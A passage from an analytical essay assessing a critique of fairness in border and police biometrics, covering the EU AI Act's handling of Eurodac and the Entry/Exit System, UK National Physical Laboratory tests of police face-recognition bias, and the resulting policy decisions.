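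A narrower version of their argument avoids the dispute. Article 14 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right to seek asylum from persecution, and the 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states from returning refugees to places where their life or freedom would be in danger. These protections mean little unless someone examines each claim fairly. A correct match can help officials deny a person that examination, and equal error rates would not reveal the denial.

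The European Court of Human Rights considered such a case in *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011). An Afghan man had entered the EU through Greece and sought asylum in Belgium. Eurodac correctly showed that Greek officials had taken his fingerprints, and Belgium sent him back under the Dublin rules. The court found that Belgium had violated his rights by exposing him to degrading conditions and a faulty asylum procedure in Greece.

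That judgment supports the narrower argument better than the Iraqi man's appeal does. He had a lawyer and two hearings, and the doubt about fairness concerns one step in the first judge's reasoning. The narrower argument also covers fewer cases, since it gives no reason to object when Germany returns someone to a country that examines asylum claims properly.

### The AI Act and the migration databases

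Valdivia and colleagues also expected the EU's AI Act, then a draft, to exempt the large migration databases and bring no substantial legal change for the migrants these systems screen. In one passage they attribute the draft to the European Parliament, but the European Commission wrote it, as their own introduction and reference list indicate.

Draft Article 83 exempted AI components of the databases that entered service before a cut-off date, unless a new or amended law significantly changed a component's design or purpose. The authors contrast this with police facial recognition in public places, which they say the Parliament had banned. The Parliament had only passed a non-binding resolution in 2021. The final Act banned live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions, and the ban has applied since February 2025.

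The final Act replaced the exemption with a deadline. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI components that enter service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030. Until then, the Act's bans still apply to them, and official evaluations of the databases must take its other requirements into account. The list of databases includes Eurodac and the Entry/Exit System, according to a copy from the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

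The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change that deadline. It postponed the main duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as biometrics and border control, from August 2026 to December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make other existing high-risk systems comply with the Act, so the migration databases have about five months longer.

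The migration databases can also change more freely in the meantime. Other existing high-risk systems must comply sooner if their design changes significantly, but Article 111 sets no such condition for these databases. The draft did, and the condition might have mattered for Eurodac, because the EU has since replaced the law governing it and added facial images. The critique was therefore wrong about a lasting exemption but right that these databases would receive special treatment.

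Both systems are now in operation. The Entry/Exit System records the faces, fingerprints and travel documents of non-EU visitors on short stays. Wahl (2026), in *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026*, reports that it now covers all external borders of the Schengen area, after a phased start in October 2025. Valdivia's paper lists it among databases that states were already using in 2022, but it was not yet in use then.

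By the summer of 2026, officials had refused entry to 43,728 people since the system's launch, according to The Connexion's *EES*. They refused 16,383 for not sufficiently justifying their trip and 8,739 because their plans would have exceeded the permitted stay. More accurate face matching would not have helped these people, since officials refused them under the entry rules.

The new Eurodac started on 12 June 2026. eu-LISA, the agency that runs it, says the system can process facial images as well as fingerprints. This makes research on face recognition, including the large differences in false match rates that Grother and colleagues found, more relevant to Eurodac than it was when the paper appeared. Marchandon and Ismail (2026) report in *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* that the system failed during an update on launch day and that several member states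 had problems.

Eurodac also covers more people than before, including people rescued at sea and people staying in the EU illegally, according to Université Côte d'Azur. *New Eurodac Rules* reports that the minimum age has fallen from 14 to six. The revised rules will cover people who receive temporary protection in future, but exempt Ukrainians. That exemption could support the charge of racialised treatment, although the EU had already set up a separate register for Ukrainians.

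Because both databases entered service before August 2027, any AI components already in them have until the end of 2030 to comply. Their providers will then have to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. EU migration law, not the Act, decides whether officials may take a six-year-old's fingerprints and which country must hear an asylum claim.

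## How was the paper received, and what can those who measure bias answer?

As of April 2026, Crossref, a registry that records references between publications, had counted only 15 works citing the journal article. This count doesn't distinguish works that agree with the paper from those that mention it in passing. No biometrics researcher appears to have published a direct rebuttal.

The expert survey by Rathgeb and colleagues suggests that the paper went largely unnoticed in the field it criticises. They first released the survey in 2021, but last checked the web links in a revised version in January 2023. By then the preprint was a year old and the journal article had just come out, yet neither is among the survey's 68 references. The best answers to the critique therefore come from people writing about bias in general.

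### Earlier critics

Valdivia and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first academic work to study fairness in biometrics from a critical and political perspective. That claim is plausible only if "fairness" means the mathematical metrics. In *When Biometrics Fail* (2011), Shoshana Magnet had already argued that biometric systems fail more often for women, people of colour and disabled people, and had examined how states use them on prisoners, welfare recipients and refugees. The objection to making such systems more accurate also had a precedent. In a 2017 essay, "Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition", Nabil Hassein argued that Black people had little reason to want better recognition from software that police would use against them.

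Earlier writers had made parts of the argument, either about algorithms or about borders. Anna Lauren Hoffmann (2019) argued that research on fair algorithms repeats the weaknesses of anti-discrimination law, such as looking for individual culprits and neglecting the social structures that give some groups an advantage. Alex Hanna and others (2020) objected that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed personal attribute even though institutions help create it. E. Tendayi Achiume, then the United Nations special rapporteur on racism, reported in 2021 that digital border technologies were reinforcing racial discrimination. Valdivia and colleagues combined these concerns with a proof and an experiment. Ribera Martínez has since contributed the phrase "debiasing paradox" (2024) to the debate.

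### Valdivia's later position

The claim in 2022 was that biometrics cannot be fair in a setting intended to discriminate. A year later, in *Datafication Genealogies beyond Algorithmic Fairness*, Valdivia and Tazzioli dropped the condition about the setting. They argue that datafication, the conversion of people and their movements into data, "intrinsically can never be fair" because of its roots in racial classification. They say it can produce racial profiles even when no algorithm is used and no one records a person's race.

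Part of their evidence comes from Francis Galton's papers. Galton compared the fingerprints of 2,082 people and found no racial pattern, but he still recommended fingerprinting in the colonies, where he thought people were often illiterate, deceitful and hard for Europeans to tell apart. The technique could therefore serve colonial rule even though it could not distinguish races. This is the most persuasive part of the paper, because it separates what a system measures from officials' reasons for using it on some people.

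Valdivia and Tazzioli also read police records from the French-Italian border, now in an archive in Nice. A form from 1940 had spaces for a person's nationality, job, parents and fingerprints. The ranking of nationalities came from the law. In 1938, as Jewish refugees tried to reach France, the government began requiring visas from Germans and Austrians, and later from Italians. British and Dutch travellers needed only a passport, and Belgians and Swiss only an identity card.

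One of Valdivia and Tazzioli's own examples complicates their argument. They report that French police now usually avoid fingerprinting the people they push back to Italy, so that France does not become responsible for their asylum claims. Officials here exclude people by choosing not to collect data, which supports the criticism of the Dublin rules but suggests that collecting data isn't what makes the exclusion unfair. They also say they chose the colony and the border because racial profiling is especially blatant there, so these cases can't establish a claim about all datafication. Elsewhere they accept that not every form of datafication hides or justifies discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with "never".

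Valdivia's blog post from the same year, *Smoke And Mirrors of the Eco-Politics of Biometrics at the Border*, is more about strategy. She counts algorithmic bias and data privacy among the distractions from asylum law. She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel for criticism that draws on the hype about a technology and adds to it. She expects "green" biometrics to be the next distraction, with critics asking about Eurodac's carbon footprint while the Dublin rules still stop people from moving. Yet she also wants researchers to study the mines, data centres, workers and waste dumps that biometrics depends on, a subject she takes up in her later work on AI supply chains.

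Valdivia assumes in the post that attention to bias takes attention away from the law. That may be true of some campaigns, but she offers no evidence of it, and a finding of bias can also lead to a wider argument about whether to use a system at all.

### The case for measuring bias

False matches harm individuals, whatever one thinks of borders or the police. *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) begins with a Black person whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false match. Robert Williams, who was arrested there in 2020 after such a match, sued the city. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, and their training must cover the software's higher error rates for people of colour. It would have been hard to argue for that training if nobody had measured the error rates.

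The gaps can still be very large. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites figures from the Federation of American Scientists on the top-performing system of March 2025. That system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This compares two extremes, and the post does not give the rates themselves. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800. Still, a ratio this large makes it hard to argue that the problem disappears as software improves.

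Engineers can try to narrow such gaps by changing the training photographs, the neural network or the scores it produces. Kotwal and Marcel report that balancing the photographs by race or sex helps less than researchers once expected. In one study they review, a training set weighted towards African faces narrowed racial gaps more than a balanced one did. Adjusting the scores is easier because it doesn't require retraining the network, but it can't recover details that the network failed to learn. Most studies find that narrowing the gaps reduces overall accuracy to some extent, although a few methods narrow the gaps and improve accuracy. Part of the problem arises when the photograph is taken, because darker skin reflects less light and the camera captures less detail in poor lighting.

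The 27 experts who answered the questionnaire from Rathgeb and colleagues broadly accepted that complete fairness may be unachievable. They saw this as a reason to set standards for acceptable gaps between groups and to keep reducing errors for everyone. They also pointed out that people are worse at recognising faces of other races, so a border guard who replaces the software would also be biased. Many wanted independent oversight of uses such as surveillance and border control. The 27 were among more than 120 people who had registered for the European Association for Biometrics' events, so their views may not represent the field.

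These answers are strongest where a wrong match causes the harm. They do not help someone like the Iraqi appellant, whose match was probably correct.

### The tests of Britain's police database

The two sides also disagree on the factual question of whether work on bias restrains a system or helps it spread. Face recognition in British policing provides some evidence.

Police can compare a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The results are only leads, and officers must look for other evidence before acting on them.

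The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the database's software, which the German company Cognitec makes. The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies and the police cadets. They added these photographs to about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and White men and women. They then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this collection and 3,914 for people who were not. Anyone the software suggested in the second set of searches was a wrong candidate.

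| Threshold | Correct person found | Wrong candidate suggested, all searches | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

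At 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the collection was about 100 times as likely to produce a wrong candidate as a search for a White woman. At 0.90 the wrong candidates disappeared, but the software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the collection, 91% of the White people and 87% of the Black people. This difference is less worrying for the public than the first, because a missed match may leave a suspect unidentified, while a wrong candidate can put an innocent person under investigation.

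That innocent person is someone whose custody photograph is in the database, usually from the same demographic group as the person in the picture. The laboratory therefore estimated which groups the top-ranked wrong candidates would come from if the people searched for had the same demographic make-up as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would account for 27% of these candidates and Black women for 9%, although they make up about 7% and 1% of people arrested in the figures the laboratory used.

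The laboratory also found that the choice of whom to search for can affect the outcome more than the software's bias. If all six groups were searched for equally often, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong top candidates. This finding supports Valdivia's emphasis on how institutions use a system, although it came from the kind of technical evaluation she considers a distraction.

### What the police changed

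Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were losing leads. The council reversed the change the following month.

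Those percentages don't measure how many useful leads the police lost, because potential matches include wrong candidates. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about seven correct matches in every hundred. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, and blurred stills would probably score lower even when the match was right.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. It may be about 0.80 or lower, because the Home Office's summary puts the success rate at the operational setting above 99%, and in the test the software reached that level only at those thresholds, where the racial gaps were plain. The council's lead for the database said the decision "was not taken lightly" and that training and manual checks protected the public, according to DESIblitz. By November 2025 forces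 had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

Publishing the report took much longer than the reversal. Ministers knew of the bias by October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The Home Office published it that December. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had heard about the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing.

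Once the results were public, they led the Home Office to ask the police inspectorate to examine how forces were using the searches. The inspectors' findings, which Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) relays from the Guardian, undermine the council's defence and include problems that unbiased software would not solve. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and in a small number of cases officers relied on matches too heavily. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

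### Did work on bias help the system to spread?

Police use of facial recognition appears to have grown in the meantime. Police ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, and CaraComp reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 in the year to March 2026. If the two figures cover the same kinds of search, the increase was at most 17%.

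Debiasing cannot explain that increase, because the police were still using the biased software. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, but forces cannot adopt it until 2027. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests on that product reports that it has settings with high accuracy and no significant differences between groups. A more obvious cause of the increase is that the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" the searches and to run one before closing any investigation.

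The promise of fairer software might still have made expansion easier to defend. The Home Office says it commissioned the tests partly to inform investment, alongside work to "significantly increase" searching. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers announced compulsory independent tests for bias and a new watchdog. The same announcement mentions £11 million to triple the number of vans with live face recognition, which scans passers-by. It also says an independent body has already tested the vans' software. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says one aim of the planned law is to support the adoption of new technologies.

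These documents show that the government presents testing and expansion as parts of one policy, but not that it would have bought fewer vans without the tests. The planned law could also restrain the police by letting the watchdog seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Showing that fairness work causes a system to spread would require a decision that depended on a fairness result, or a comparison with similar forces that had no such result to cite.

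Concern about bias can stop deployments, at least for a time, though it does not always do so. Essex Police paused its live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

What happened in South Wales is better evidence for Valdivia's side. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case that Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had brought over live face recognition. One reason was that the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the software, NEC's NeoFace, and reported in 2023 that it could be used at settings where its results did not differ significantly by race or sex. The force resumed live deployments that year. The favourable result on bias had removed one of the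 legal obstacles, though the court had also objected to how much discretion officers had over whom to look for and where.

South Wales officers also use NeoFace on their phones to check the faces of people they encounter. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports 2025 figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children, and 24% of the people they chose were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested there. With so few scans, the gap between 24% and 11% is roughly 35 people. Testing the software cannot detect this pattern, because officers decide whom to photograph before the software compares any faces. The force acknowledged "concerns about disproportionality" and is reviewing its approach.
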